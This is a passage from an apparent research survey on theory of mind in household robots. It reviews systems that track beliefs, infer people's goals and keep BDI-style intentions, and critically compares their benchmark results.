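One module describes what has changed in the scene. A second component, the trigger, takes this description, the belief table and a list of recent operations as input and selects the next operation. It can create or update an entry in either part of the table, start the reasoning module, start the action module, or do nothing (`noop`). It also selects the person, object and location the operation concerns from a list of valid ones. The trigger can run several times on the same observation, and stops when it selects the action module or `noop`.

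With the man and his mug, the process might go as follows:

1. The man puts the mug in the cupboard and leaves. The trigger records the mug's location as a fact and as his belief.
2. His daughter moves the mug. The trigger changes the fact to "dishwasher" and leaves his belief alone.
3. He comes back and reads the newspaper. His belief is false, but he isn't looking for the mug, so the trigger chooses `noop`.
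4. He opens the cupboard and starts searching. The trigger starts the reasoning module, which compares the two entries and concludes that his false belief is stopping him from getting what he wants.
5. The trigger starts the action module, which writes a short sequence of commands for fetching the mug and giving it to him.

Step 3 follows from a rule used throughout the design, that the robot steps in only when a false belief gets in the way of what the person is doing. This seems sensible for mugs, since a robot that corrected every mistake about where things are would be exhausting to live with. The rule is worse for hazards. If a man reading his newspaper wrongly believes the stove is off, the mistake may not interfere with his reading, but the robot should still tell him. Even with mugs, waiting for the person to get stuck means he makes a wasted trip to the cupboard.

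The trigger relies on rules that Zhang and colleagues call cognitive skills. A language model produced them by comparing successful and failed practice runs and writing down when each operation was appropriate. Some rules are firm enough for ordinary software to apply. If one of these matches the situation and no rule forbids the operation, the trigger carries it out immediately. Otherwise, a language model chooses with the relevant rules in its prompt. The practice runs are separate from the test runs, and the rules stay fixed during testing.

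### What the MindHelper results show

Zhang and colleagues compared MindClaw with nine models that received the observations and chose actions directly. These are the results for MindClaw and four of them:

| System | Task accuracy | PIR | PSR | PIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.80% | 10.59% | 99.51% | 55.05% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.25% | 0.00% | 86.61% | 43.31% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.00% | 12.05% | 94.27% | 53.16% |
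| OneThinker | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 50.00% |
| MindClaw | 14.36% | 35.71% | 99.90% | 67.81% |

The direct models mostly did nothing. OneThinker, a video-reasoning model, stayed silent in every episode, including those where someone needed help. MindClaw did much better, but it still failed to step in on time in almost two thirds of the episodes that required it, and it completed about one task in seven.

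These figures are from the paper's main results table (Table II), which its abstract and text contradict in places. The abstract gives MindClaw's PIR as 36.63%, and the text gives the same number as its PIA. The text also reports a 17.33-point gain in PIA, but the table shows a gain of about 12 points over the best direct model. It is also puzzling that Gemini completed 2.25% of the tasks while getting none of the reference actions right. These errors probably don't change the overall picture, because MindClaw differs so much from the direct models, but small differences in the table deserve little weight.

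MindClaw also used fewer tokens, averaging 4,511 per episode, compared with 9,036 for GPT-5.4 and 8,570 for Qwen3-VL-4B. It made fewer model calls, and the calls were shorter (155 tokens on average, against 242 and 198). Its lead is therefore unlikely to come from the extra computation of writing more text, the confound discussed in the previous section.

The comparison still says little about whether explicit beliefs help, because MindClaw had rules from practice runs on the benchmark and the direct models did not. The ablation is better evidence, because the version without a belief table keeps those rules:

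| Version of MindClaw | Task accuracy | PIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 14.36% | 67.81% |
| Without the cognitive skills | 3.06% | 65.26% |
| Without the belief table | 0.00% | 61.39% |

With its belief table but without the skills, MindClaw completed slightly fewer tasks than GPT-5.4 did on its own by direct prediction. One reason the table did not help enough is that the trigger selected `noop` 61% of the time when it should have created an entry for someone's belief.

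Without the belief table, the system completed no tasks. The table contains both records, so removing it also removes the robot's memory of where things are, which makes the result weaker evidence for tracking beliefs. The scores suggest that the lost memory contributed to the failure. For PIA to be 61.39%, PIR must have been at least 22.78%, even if PSR was perfect. The system therefore still stepped in at the right time in more than a fifth of the episodes where someone needed help, but it never completed the task. A robot would behave this way if it could see that a man was searching for something but had forgotten where the thing was. An ablation that kept `visual_facts` and deleted only `actor_beliefs` would be more informative.

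A second problem with removing the table is that the rest of MindClaw is designed to use it. The same problem affects an ablation of CoBel-World, a system for pairs of simulated household agents that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*. Each agent writes down what it believes about the house and what it thinks its partner believes, for example that Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom. It also predicts what its partner will do, and sends a message only if their beliefs or plans seem to conflict.

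With GPT-4o, the full CoBel-World system needed an average of 52 steps to finish a household task. Replacing its symbolic notation with ordinary sentences raised this to 55, so the notation made little difference. Removing the module that updates beliefs and makes predictions raised it to 68. CoELA, an older system designed without this kind of belief tracking, needed only about 61, so some of the 16-step increase probably comes from removing a module that the rest of CoBel-World was designed to rely on. An ablation like this can therefore overstate how much explicit beliefs contribute.

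### Replacing the written record with a learned one

MindClaw and CoBel-World store beliefs in a form people can read. Two other projects tried learning the representation with a neural network instead, but neither gives a good reason to do so.

*CausalMind* (2025), Lejeune's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, builds on an agent called MindForge. At each step in MindForge, a language model fills in a template with the agent's current beliefs, desires and intentions, and does the same for the agent's partner. Lejeune worried that this only imitates causal reasoning. CausalMind converts the three states into numbers and uses a trained network to update them after each observation, aiming to learn separate variables for what the agent believes, wants and does.

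The new version, CausalMind, did worse than MindForge in a simulated kitchen. MindForge picked up an egg in 90% of attempts and CausalMind in 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the harder task of frying the egg, MindForge succeeded in 20% of attempts and CausalMind in none. Neither could serve a fried egg with toast.

Lejeune's diagnosis is more useful than the scores. The correct next action was "Move Around" in about 90% of the artificial training examples, and the network learned to predict it almost regardless of the agent's beliefs and desires. Its accuracy on actions was 0.95 overall but 0.36 on examples where the correct action was a different one. The experiment therefore shows that this network failed to learn BDI updates from this dataset, but not whether a better network or dataset would have worked. Both agents also misperceived the state of their environment. They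 would put the egg in the pan, decide that it was cooked without turning on the stove, and move on. A method of updating beliefs can do little to correct such errors if it starts from a wrong observation.

Nayak, Shaik and Wang's *Belief-Aware VLM Model for Human-like Reasoning* (2026) uses "belief" in a different sense. Their system searches a memory of earlier video clips for those most similar to the current one and blends them into a single vector, which they call the belief. Adding this vector to a trained VLM raised its accuracy on questions about kitchen videos from 44.6% to 48.8%, but didn't change its accuracy on questions about where the person was looking. This is evidence that relevant examples help a model understand a video. The vector doesn't separate what is true from what the person thinks, so the result has no bearing on whether a robot should track false beliefs. The study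 also didn't test planning.

### Having a program keep track of events

PDDL-Mind, by contrast, moves the record-keeping out of the neural network entirely. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built it, in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, to find out why language models fail at questions about other people's beliefs and goals. A model might misread the story, lose track of events, or track them correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about what someone believes or wants.

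The system uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for describing actions to planning software. The researchers wrote a file that defines seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. For each action, the file states what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. It also has entries for whether a person has seen an object or heard a statement. A language model translates the story into a starting state and a list of these actions. An ordinary program then goes through the list in order, carrying out the actions that are possible and skipping the rest. Finally, the language model answers the question using the resulting record of events. This takes three calls to the model, and the program's checks require almost no computation.

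Yi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on two sets of questions about people in simulated homes. MMToM-QA follows one person at a time, and MuMa-ToM involves several people who also talk to one another.

| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| Story translated into actions, with no program to track states | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Full PDDL-Mind | 88.3% | 88.8% |
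| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Most of the improvement came from translating the story into a list of actions, and having a program track the consequences added another 9 to 11 points. So GPT-4o scored low with ordinary prompting largely because it failed to keep track of what happened in the story. Yi and colleagues argue that such benchmarks mainly test parsing and state tracking, and that researchers should be cautious about treating them as tests of reasoning about minds.

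This supports the idea behind a belief table, though PDDL-Mind has an easier task than a household robot. It reads a written account that already identifies the people, objects and events, and its seven actions cover nearly everything that can happen in these stories. When the language model wrote the definitions itself, accuracy fell to 74.9% and 78.9%. PDDL-Mind also only answers questions, so its scores don't show whether a robot with the same record would act more helpfully.

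The largest gains were on questions about goals. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 85.7% on goal questions and from 85.3% to 91.0% on belief questions. This makes sense because what someone saw and left alone often shows what they want, and a model that has lost track of what they saw can't use that evidence.

A model can still reason badly from a correct record. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the remaining mistakes and found that 13 came from a faulty record and 27 from faulty reasoning about a correct one. In one of the 27, a woman named Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. The record had all of this right, but GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips.

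## Desire: working out what a person wants

A system can have an accurate account of what someone did and still get their goal wrong, as GPT-4o did with Karen and the chips. Researchers have mainly used two methods to infer goals from actions. Some label examples with the person's goal and train a network to output the goal before it picks an action. Others use a language model not trained on the task to predict what the person would do under each possible goal, then compare those predictions with what the person did.

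### Training a network to name the task first

Wan and colleagues took the training route with a system called FISER, short for Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning. A woman works in a simulated house for a while, stops, and asks a robot for help, often in vague words. FISER treats three things as hidden from the robot:

- her overall plan, which is a set of conditions she wants to bring about, such as an organised bedroom
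- the subgoal she wants help with, such as having all the books in the box
- the task she has in mind for the robot, such as handing her one particular book

(Wan and colleagues call these "intentions". The plan and the subgoal are states of the world that she wants, so "desires" fits them better.)

The full version of FISER has three functions. Write $s$ for the current state of the house, $\tau$ for the record of the woman's actions, $u$ for her instruction, $p^*$ for the subgoal and $G^r$ for the robot's task. Then

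$$\text{plan recognition:}\quad (s, \tau, u) \to p^*$$

$$\text{task recognition:}\quad (s, p^*, u) \to G^r$$

$$\text{planning:}\quad (s, p^*, G^r) \to \text{the robot's actions}$$

A simpler version leaves out plan recognition, and the other two functions use the record $\tau$ where the full version uses $p^*$.

A single small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, does all of this with about five million parameters. Two thirds of the way through its layers, the network outputs the robot's task, which replaces the woman's instruction as input to the remaining layers. In the full version, the network also outputs the subgoal one third of the way through, as four symbols (for example *for-all*, *book*, *inside*, *box*), which replace the record of her actions. The later layers therefore receive the network's guesses instead of the evidence behind them.

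Wan and colleagues trained these networks in two ways. In joint training, one network learns to output both the right task and the right actions, so errors in the actions also change how it represents the task. In separate training, one module learns to name the task while another learns to plan from correct task labels. The planner receives the first module's mistaken labels only at test time.

### Results on HandMeThat

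The test was HandMeThat, a text-based benchmark with four levels of difficulty. On level 1 the instruction is unambiguous, so the robot only has to plan. On level 2 it has to infer the goal from what the woman did earlier. Level 3 adds reasoning about her choice of words. If there are books all over the room but only one coat, and she asks for "that from the sofa", she probably wants a book, because she could have asked for the coat without saying where it was. On level 4, the episode doesn't give the robot enough information to identify the object. She might need one more piece of fruit for a picnic when there are several kinds in the fridge, and the robot can only guess which she prefers.

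The robot gets one attempt of four or five steps, because with more steps it could succeed by trying every object in the house. These are the percentages of episodes in which it achieved the right task:

| Level | People | Plain Transformer | Task named first, joint training | Task named first, separate training | Subgoal and task named, separate training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100.0 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 89.0 | 72.0 |
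| 2 | 80.0 | 55.3 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 36.3 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 51.0 |

The plain Transformer predicts actions directly. It has a similar design but no goal labels. The version that named the task first, with separate training, beat it on every level. This is some of the clearest evidence that an explicit goal can improve action, since the models are nearly the same size and learned from the same episodes.

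The level 1 result complicates the explanation. There is nothing to work out about the woman on level 1, yet naming the task raised success by 11 points, so that part of the gain can't come from understanding her better. This gain disappeared under joint training, which scored slightly below the plain Transformer, so it probably comes from training the planner on correct, precisely stated tasks. Wan and colleagues similarly conclude that planning and inferring goals need different internal representations and that training them together does harm.

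Level 2 is better evidence for goal inference. Joint training gained 18 points there, almost as much as separate training. But the plain Transformer had no goal labels to learn from, so the gain has two possible explanations. The labels might have taught the network what to look for in the woman's actions, or naming a task might have helped it choose what to do. Testing a network that trained on the labels but didn't feed its guess into the later layers would distinguish between them.

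Adding the subgoal cut the level 1 score from 89.0% to 72.0%. Wan and colleagues argue that predicting a high-level goal takes capacity away from planning simple actions, but their own figures suggest another cause. With the subgoal added, the network named the right object in 82.4% of level 1 episodes, down from 93.4%, and this step came before a separate module planned the actions. The predicted subgoal was right only 74.4% of the time, and because it replaced the record of what the woman had done, later steps could not correct a wrong guess. Level 1 instructions hardly need a subgoal, so predicting one added a risk of error with no benefit.

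On level 4, the subgoal raised success from 42.7% to 51.0%. At this level, the instruction and the scene leave several answers possible, and knowing which subgoals people tend to have narrows them down.

Oddly, the best networks did much better than people on levels 3 and 4, and even the plain Transformer beat them on level 4. The networks trained on many episodes from the same generator as the test, so they could learn which goals it produces most often, whereas a person has to rely on what real people want. The gap probably reflects this training, rather than a five-million-parameter network understanding people better than people do. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) warns that deep learning models may solve theory-of-mind tests with shortcuts. Knowing the generator's most common goals is arguably one such shortcut, and it would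 help little in a real home.

Naming the right object also didn't guarantee success. On level 3, the separately trained network named it in 76.5% of episodes but completed the task in only 52.3%.

### Prompting larger models with the same steps

Wan and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models available. With a prompt that included examples and a description of the possible goals, it scored 82% on level 1 and 25%, 13% and 9% on the others. Asking it to infer the robot's task before acting changed these figures to 80%, 36%, 18% and 17%. So the extra step helped where the instruction was ambiguous and made no real difference where it wasn't. (The paper says that naming the task improved GPT-4 Turbo on every level, which is true only in comparison with a more basic prompt.)

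Some of GPT-4 Turbo's errors were reasonable guesses that the benchmark didn't allow for. When the woman was making soup, it chose a radish because some soups contain radish, but no soup in HandMeThat does. Its choice was less reasonable in other cases, when it handed her something she had just put away.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of the method, ran FISER's prompts on GPT-5, two smaller GPT-5 models and a small open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. It compared them with CEMIR, which adds a generated description and a generated picture of each of the person's actions instead of asking the model to infer a goal in stages. The four models were tested at four levels, with 100 episodes per level, and none of the 16 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between the methods.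 Results varied much more between models than between methods.

The study doesn't show that newer models can do without the explicit steps, because it compares two ways of elaborating on the input and doesn't include direct action prediction. With 100 episodes per comparison and a correction for multiple comparisons, it could also have missed a difference of ten points. CEMIR's pictures add no information, since they come from text the model already has, and the result may only mean that both methods do about as well as a good model would with neither.

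### Inverse planning with a language model

CLIPS, the inverse-planning system described earlier, uses a planner to predict how a person would behave under each possible goal. This requires a formal model of the world and a new planning problem for every goal. A language model can replace the planner because it can predict roughly what a person who wants tea would do next, even if no one has written a formal model of the kitchen.

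Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, built a system of this kind. After the person acts, it does three things:

1. For each candidate goal, the language model lists actions that a person with that goal might plausibly take.
2. The language model compares each list with what the person actually did and gives the goal a compatibility score.
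3. The system multiplies each goal's previous probability by its score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

In symbols, if $b_t(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ before the latest action and $q_t(g)$ is its score,

$$b_{t+1}(g) = \frac{q_t(g)\, b_t(g)}{\sum_{g'} q_t(g')\, b_t(g')}$$

Here is how this might go with four candidate goals and some invented scores:

| | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Goal D |
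| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability at the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Score for the first action | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability after it | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score for the second action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability after it | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The second action fits A and B equally well, so the odds between them stay at three to one. It still makes A more probable, because it makes C and D less probable.

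A single action is often weak evidence of what a person wants. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from a block-stacking puzzle, in which a model sees a few moves and a list of possible final stacks. In one case, the model gave every goal the same likelihood because the evidence didn't favour any of them. When the moves were picking up block A, stacking it on S and stacking C on A, the model chose the goal with those three blocks in that order.

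### A robot arm and five students

Mangalindan and colleagues tested their system on a physical robot arm. In a task based on the board game La Boca, a person and the arm took turns building a structure from coloured pieces and could talk to each other. Each had a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and the finished structure had to match both. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model chosen for speed, did the reasoning, and a conventional program rejected physically impossible moves, such as placing a piece with nothing under it.

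There were four candidates for the person's picture. Three were pictures that participants might really receive, and the fourth was a decoy that nobody received. Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot, in random order:

| Version | Mean steps | Participants who finished | Mean trust score afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
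| Same language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The comparison between the first two rows is well designed because the two versions differed only in whether the planner and the conversation module received the goal estimate. The robot chose a subgoal before each move even without the estimate, so the comparison is a test of inferring the partner's goal, not of explicit reasoning in general.

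Five people are too few to establish that goal inference made a difference. Together they took 26 steps with it and 32 without, and one participant's bad session could account for the gap. If goal inference made no difference and ties were impossible, all five people's results would still differ in the same direction one time in 16. So even if all five had finished faster with it, the result would fall just short of the usual significance threshold on a simple sign test. Five people also can't balance the six possible orders of three conditions, which matters because participants presumably got better with practice. The study can show that the method runs on a real arm with real people, and that nothing went badly wrong.

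There was also little time for the estimate to help. The system updated it after every second step, so a typical task had two updates, and the second came when the structure was nearly finished. The average probability of the correct picture rose with both updates, but the version without goal inference had the same history in its prompt and could ask the person what they needed.

The reinforcement-learning policy is the closest thing in the study to direct action prediction. Its score of 10.2 is not a completion time, because four of the five participants gave up on it in frustration after eight to fourteen steps. In simulation, two reinforcement-learning policies working together succeeded in all ten attempts, in five steps on average. Two language-model planners succeeded in only six of ten, and a mixed pair never succeeded. The policies had trained with each other and had probably developed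 habits that only a similar partner could follow. Their failure with people may therefore be due more to their training partners than to the lack of an explicit goal. The language-model planners did better with people than with each other, which suggests that the participants did a good part of the coordinating.

### Telling help from hindrance

A person's goal is harder to infer when it concerns someone else. Kevin asks Jessica where a magazine is, and she sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. She was trying to help if she thought the magazine was there, but to get in his way if she knew it wasn't. Her words are the same in both cases, so a robot can't infer what she wants without considering what she believes.

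This example comes from *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark of household interactions that PDDL-Mind was also tested on. It has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 scenes in VirtualHome, each presented partly in video and partly in text. Because the same behaviour can fit several combinations of belief and goal, each question specifies some of the beliefs and goals, and the test-taker must infer the missing one. For instance, a question might be whether Jessica is helping or hindering, given that she knows what is in the cabinet.

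Shi and colleagues' own system, LIMP, uses inverse planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro extracts the actions from the video, and GPT-4o combines them with the text and fills in gaps. (If someone "grabs some object" from the fridge and the text mentions juice, the object is probably juice.) GPT-4o then turns each answer into a hypothesis $H$ about what the person believes, whether they want to help or hinder, and what they think the other person wants. Finally, it estimates how likely each of the person's actions $a_t$ and utterances $u_t$ would be under that hypothesis:

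$$P(H \mid \text{events}) \propto P(H) \prod_t P(a_t \mid \text{earlier events}, H)\; P(u_t \mid \text{earlier events}, H)$$

In one scene, a person puts a potato in the fridge and later tells someone looking for a potato that there is one in the fridge. A person who wanted to hinder the search would be unlikely to say this, so the hindering hypothesis becomes less probable.

| | Beliefs | Helping or hindering | Beliefs about another's goal | All questions |
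| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9% | 43.9% | 46.9% | 56.4% |
| LIMP | 93.4% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 76.6% |
| People | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 93.5% |

Guessing would score about 33% with three options per question, so the models on their own were not far above chance on questions about goals. Removing the inverse-planning step lowered LIMP's score from 76.6% to 55.3%. Shi and colleagues explain this by saying that language models can produce behaviour from a goal more easily than they can infer a goal from behaviour. GPT-4o can readily write a lie for someone who wants to mislead Kevin, but is worse at spotting that Jessica's directions were a lie.

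The explanation is plausible, but PDDL-Mind makes it less convincing. It also used GPT-4o, did no inverse planning, and scored 88.8% on the same benchmark by keeping a better record of events. The comparison isn't quite fair to LIMP, which had to work from videos, whereas PDDL-Mind was given a written account. Shi and colleagues tested whether poor perception was the problem by giving GPT-4o the true actions, and its score only rose to 53.2%. Yet GPT-4o reached 79.6% when Yi and colleagues had a story translated into a list of actions, even without a program to track the actions' effects. It's unclear why the two results differ so much. Perhaps PDDL-Mind's notation also records the starting locations and who saw or heard what, which GPT-4o has to work out when given a bare list of actions. If so, a better record of events could have provided some of what inverse planning contributed to LIMP.

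Inverse planning alone is not enough to do well on the benchmark. BIP-ALM, an earlier system that uses it, scored 33.9%, no better than guessing. It considers one person's beliefs and goals and cannot represent wanting to help or hinder someone.

### Mishearing "cereal"

A robot can also use inverse planning to infer what somebody probably said. In *SIFToM*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider a person who asks for a tomato in a noisy kitchen. A speech recogniser might transcribe this as "potato", and the robot would then bring the wrong item. If the person is making a salad, the robot should suspect that it misheard.

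SIFToM first tries the cheap method. The speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the request, and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, converts the transcript into a task for the robot along with a probability. If the task is valid and the probability is high enough, the system accepts it and stops. Otherwise it watches what the person has been doing, infers their likely goals by inverse planning, and works out which tasks they might hand over. It then picks the task with the highest combined probability:

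$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{actions}, \text{speech}) \propto P(\text{task} \mid \text{speech}) \sum_{G} P(\text{actions} \mid G)\, P(G)$$

The sum runs over the joint goals $G$ that include this task for the robot. The person's own part of the goal determines how probable their actions are.

Ying and colleagues collected 280 spoken instructions for VirtualHome and made over 3,000 recordings from them by adding noise, accents and mispronunciations. They also recorded 36 videos of a person making breakfast and asking Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, to fetch something. These are the percentages of requests for which each system inferred the right task:

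| System | Simulated home | Breakfast videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sees the actions but hears nothing | 44% | 64% |
| Whisper, then Llama | 64% | 50% |
| Whisper, with Llama correcting the transcript from the visual context | 66% | 58% |
| RobustGER, a recogniser with built-in error correction | 69% | 61% |
| Gemini Pro with speech and visual context | 70% | 64% |
| SIFToM | 74% | 83% |
| People | 80% | 100% |

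The third row is the most informative comparison because that system also combines Whisper, Llama and visual information but doesn't do inverse planning. SIFToM scored 8 points higher than that system in the simulated home and 25 points higher on the videos. With only 36 videos, each figure in the last column could easily be off by ten points, but SIFToM scored higher in both tests.

SIFToM's mistakes were also less harmful. In about 70% of its wrong guesses, it still did something useful, such as fetching an item the person needed but hadn't asked for, compared with under 40% for the other systems. It slowed the person down in 10% of trials, compared with more than 18% for each of the others. In a household this may matter more than accuracy, because bringing a plate the person will soon need helps them more than bringing something they don't need.

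The 36 videos from the real kitchen tested only goal inference, not whether the robot delivered what the person wanted. Ying and colleagues describe only one robot demonstration in that kitchen. The person had put a bowl and milk on the table, Whisper transcribed the spoken request as one for a "CD box", and Spot fetched the cereal. This shows that the parts can work together, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often the robot would succeed.

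### How people infer goals

Inverse planning began as a theory of how people understand one another. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) tested how well it describes them, using 60 participants and coloured blocks. In half the trials, participants saw a hand taking hold of one or two blocks in an arrangement and judged which of two final arrangements the person was aiming for. In the other half, they saw the starting and final arrangements and judged which of two first moves the person had made.

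The researchers' model, GenEA, finds plans for reaching each arrangement. Unlike most earlier models of this kind, it gives the person a body with two arms and uses a physics simulator, so it can take advantage of the fact that pulling out a lower block makes the ones above it fall. It then assumes that cheaper plans are more likely:

$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{goal}) \propto e^{-\kappa C(\text{plan})}$$

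where $C$ is the kinetic energy of the movements and $\kappa$ sets how strongly people prefer to save effort.

GenEA's preferences correlated with people's at $r = 0.88$, higher than for a version without physics, simple distance rules, or ChatGPT v5 judging directly from the images. The model also matched people's uncertainty. In one trial, a hand picked up a single block whose place in one of the two arrangements was ready for it, and people strongly favoured one goal. When two hands picked up two blocks from the same arrangement, both goals were plausible, and neither people nor GenEA clearly favoured one. People also took longer to respond when the model's evidence was more evenly balanced ($r = -0.54$ between evidence strength and response time).

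This is good evidence that people interpret actions by considering which plans would be efficient, but it doesn't show that a robot should do the same. The study measured agreement with people's judgements, so ChatGPT's lower score doesn't mean that it was wrong more often. The trials offered only two options and showed the possible goals in full. A robot that walks into a kitchen and sees someone holding a spoon has a far harder task. GenEA also receives the positions of the blocks as data, and Shah and colleagues say that it would need a perception system before it could help a robot.

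### When the right goal isn't on the list

Nearly all of these systems choose from a supplied list of goals. The list in the La Boca study had four. LIMP takes its hypotheses from the answer options of a multiple-choice question, and *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers had evaluated LIMP and BIP-ALM only on questions of that type. SIFToM must be given every possible goal in advance. FISER can name only subgoals that fit its vocabulary, which is enough for HandMeThat but would be restrictive in a house where someone might want something outside that vocabulary.

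An incomplete list of goals can make the robot confident in a wrong one, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other and doesn't test whether any of them explains the behavior well. Suppose a man is mending a lamp on the kitchen table, and the robot's list contains only making tea and making toast. Neither goal predicts what he is doing, and the scores might be 0.02 for tea and 0.001 for toast. After rescaling the scores to sum to 1, the robot is 95% sure that he wants tea.

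If the designer keeps the low scores, a system could treat them as a warning and refuse to act when every goal predicts the person's behaviour badly. NOPA does something similar when it discards a candidate goal because the person departs from the predicted plan. The decoy in the La Boca study doesn't test for this, because it adds a wrong goal to a list that always contains the right one. A harder test would remove the right goal from the list.

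A language model can also write the list of hypotheses itself. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that does this before inverse planning and that did better than other methods on several kinds of theory-of-mind question. But the system sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, and its likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. The second weakness would matter in a kitchen, where somebody filling a kettle could plausibly be making tea, making tea for two or just boiling water.

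*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) trained one vision-language model to watch a video and propose up to five goals, and another to choose among them. (The paper uses "intention" for what this report calls a goal, and says it treats the two terms as interchangeable.) When the benchmark supplied five answers, the second model chose correctly 85% of the time on the test set, compared with 78% for people.

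Without those answers, the results were much less impressive. The researchers scored the free-form replies by how closely they matched a reference answer, so the scores aren't comparable with the 85%, and a correct reply in different words could score poorly. Their two-stage method did better on most measures than models they had fine-tuned to answer directly. However, a 4-billion-parameter model with no extra training, answering in one step, beat the two-stage method on six of the eight measures, even though the two-stage method used a larger model to propose goals. The study therefore provides little evidence that listing candidates first works better than answering directly when goals are open-ended.

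### When people don't act rationally

Inverse planning also assumes that people's actions are roughly efficient. The usual formula, which SIFToM and GenEA both use in some form, allows for mistakes by making inefficient actions less likely instead of impossible. The temperature, $T$, controls how much error the formula allows, and is the inverse of GenEA's $\kappa$.

Suppose tea is in a cupboard on the left of the kitchen and coffee is in one on the right, and going the wrong way adds three steps. A man who wants tea walks to the right because he is thinking about something else. The odds that the robot should give to coffee over tea are

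$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{coffee})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{tea})} = e^{3/T}$$

if the two goals were equally likely to begin with. With $T = 1$, one absent-minded turn makes the odds 20 to 1, and the robot is 95% sure that he wants coffee. With $T = 3$ the odds are 2.7 to 1, or 73%. The higher temperature makes the robot harder to fool, but it also learns less from every sensible thing that he does.

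Raising the temperature helps only if mistakes are random. If the man turns right every morning out of habit, the robot treats each turn as new evidence that he wants coffee, and after two turns the odds are over 7 to 1 even with $T = 3$. The same problem arises with someone who can't reach the left-hand cupboard, or who has a false belief that the robot doesn't know about. In these cases the robot needs a better model of the person. GenEA could help with physical differences, since a designer could change the model's limbs or strength to match a particular person, although Shah and colleagues haven't tested this.

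Language models might do better than planners here, because they have learned from text about people who are forgetful, habitual and lazy. A planner that assumes efficiency will never predict that a man goes to the fridge, stares into it and closes it again, but a language model might. Mangalindan and colleagues ask their language model for plausible rather than optimal actions, which allows for inefficient behaviour, but their participants were students concentrating on a puzzle. Deliberate deception is even harder to handle. Rahimi and colleagues assume that nobody in their videos is deceptive or attempting the impossible. LIMP does allow for people who mislead others, but only because hindering is one of the three social goals in its benchmark, and it still got about a third of those questions wrong with GPT-4o doing the reasoning.

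## Intention: committing to a course of action before moving

A robot that has correctly inferred what someone wants must still choose a course of action and follow it long enough to finish. In the BDI model, an intention is the course of action the robot has committed to. Robotics papers also use the word in two other senses, and a result about one sense is easily mistaken for a result about another.

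Suppose a woman at her desk says "I want to call my friend", an instruction that Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave to a robot arm in *IntentionVLA*. "Intention" could then mean any of these:

| What the word refers to | In this case | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person's hidden purpose | She wants her phone | She has it, or no longer wants it |
| The robot's commitment to a plan | Fetch the phone from the shelf and put it in her hand | The plan is finished, impossible or pointless |
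| The immediate purpose of a movement | The gripper is heading for the phone | The gripper gets there |

Confusing these leads to practical errors. If a program records the woman's wish only as a task for the robot, the robot may keep fetching the phone after a colleague has already passed it to her. If the program records the purpose of a person's movement as the person's own purpose, the robot will open the cupboard for the man looking for his mug. And if a designer treats "reaching for the phone" as a commitment, the robot has nothing to go back to when someone knocks the phone to the floor, because the label covered only that one reach.

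### How BDI software keeps a commitment

Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, reduce a BDI program to a four-step loop. The agent collects new events, updates its beliefs, selects plans, and carries out part of a plan it has adopted. The last step changes the world and produces new events, and the loop starts again.

Most of these programs don't work out plans from scratch. A programmer writes a library of them, each with a goal, some conditions and a list of steps:

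- **Goal:** the woman has her phone
- **Conditions:** the phone is on the shelf, and the robot's gripper is empty
- **Steps:** go to the shelf, pick up the phone, take it to her

If the robot has this goal and believes the conditions hold, it can adopt the plan. The program then stores the plan and a marker of how far the robot has got. This stored record is the intention. On the next pass through the loop, the robot continues from the marker instead of deliberating again.

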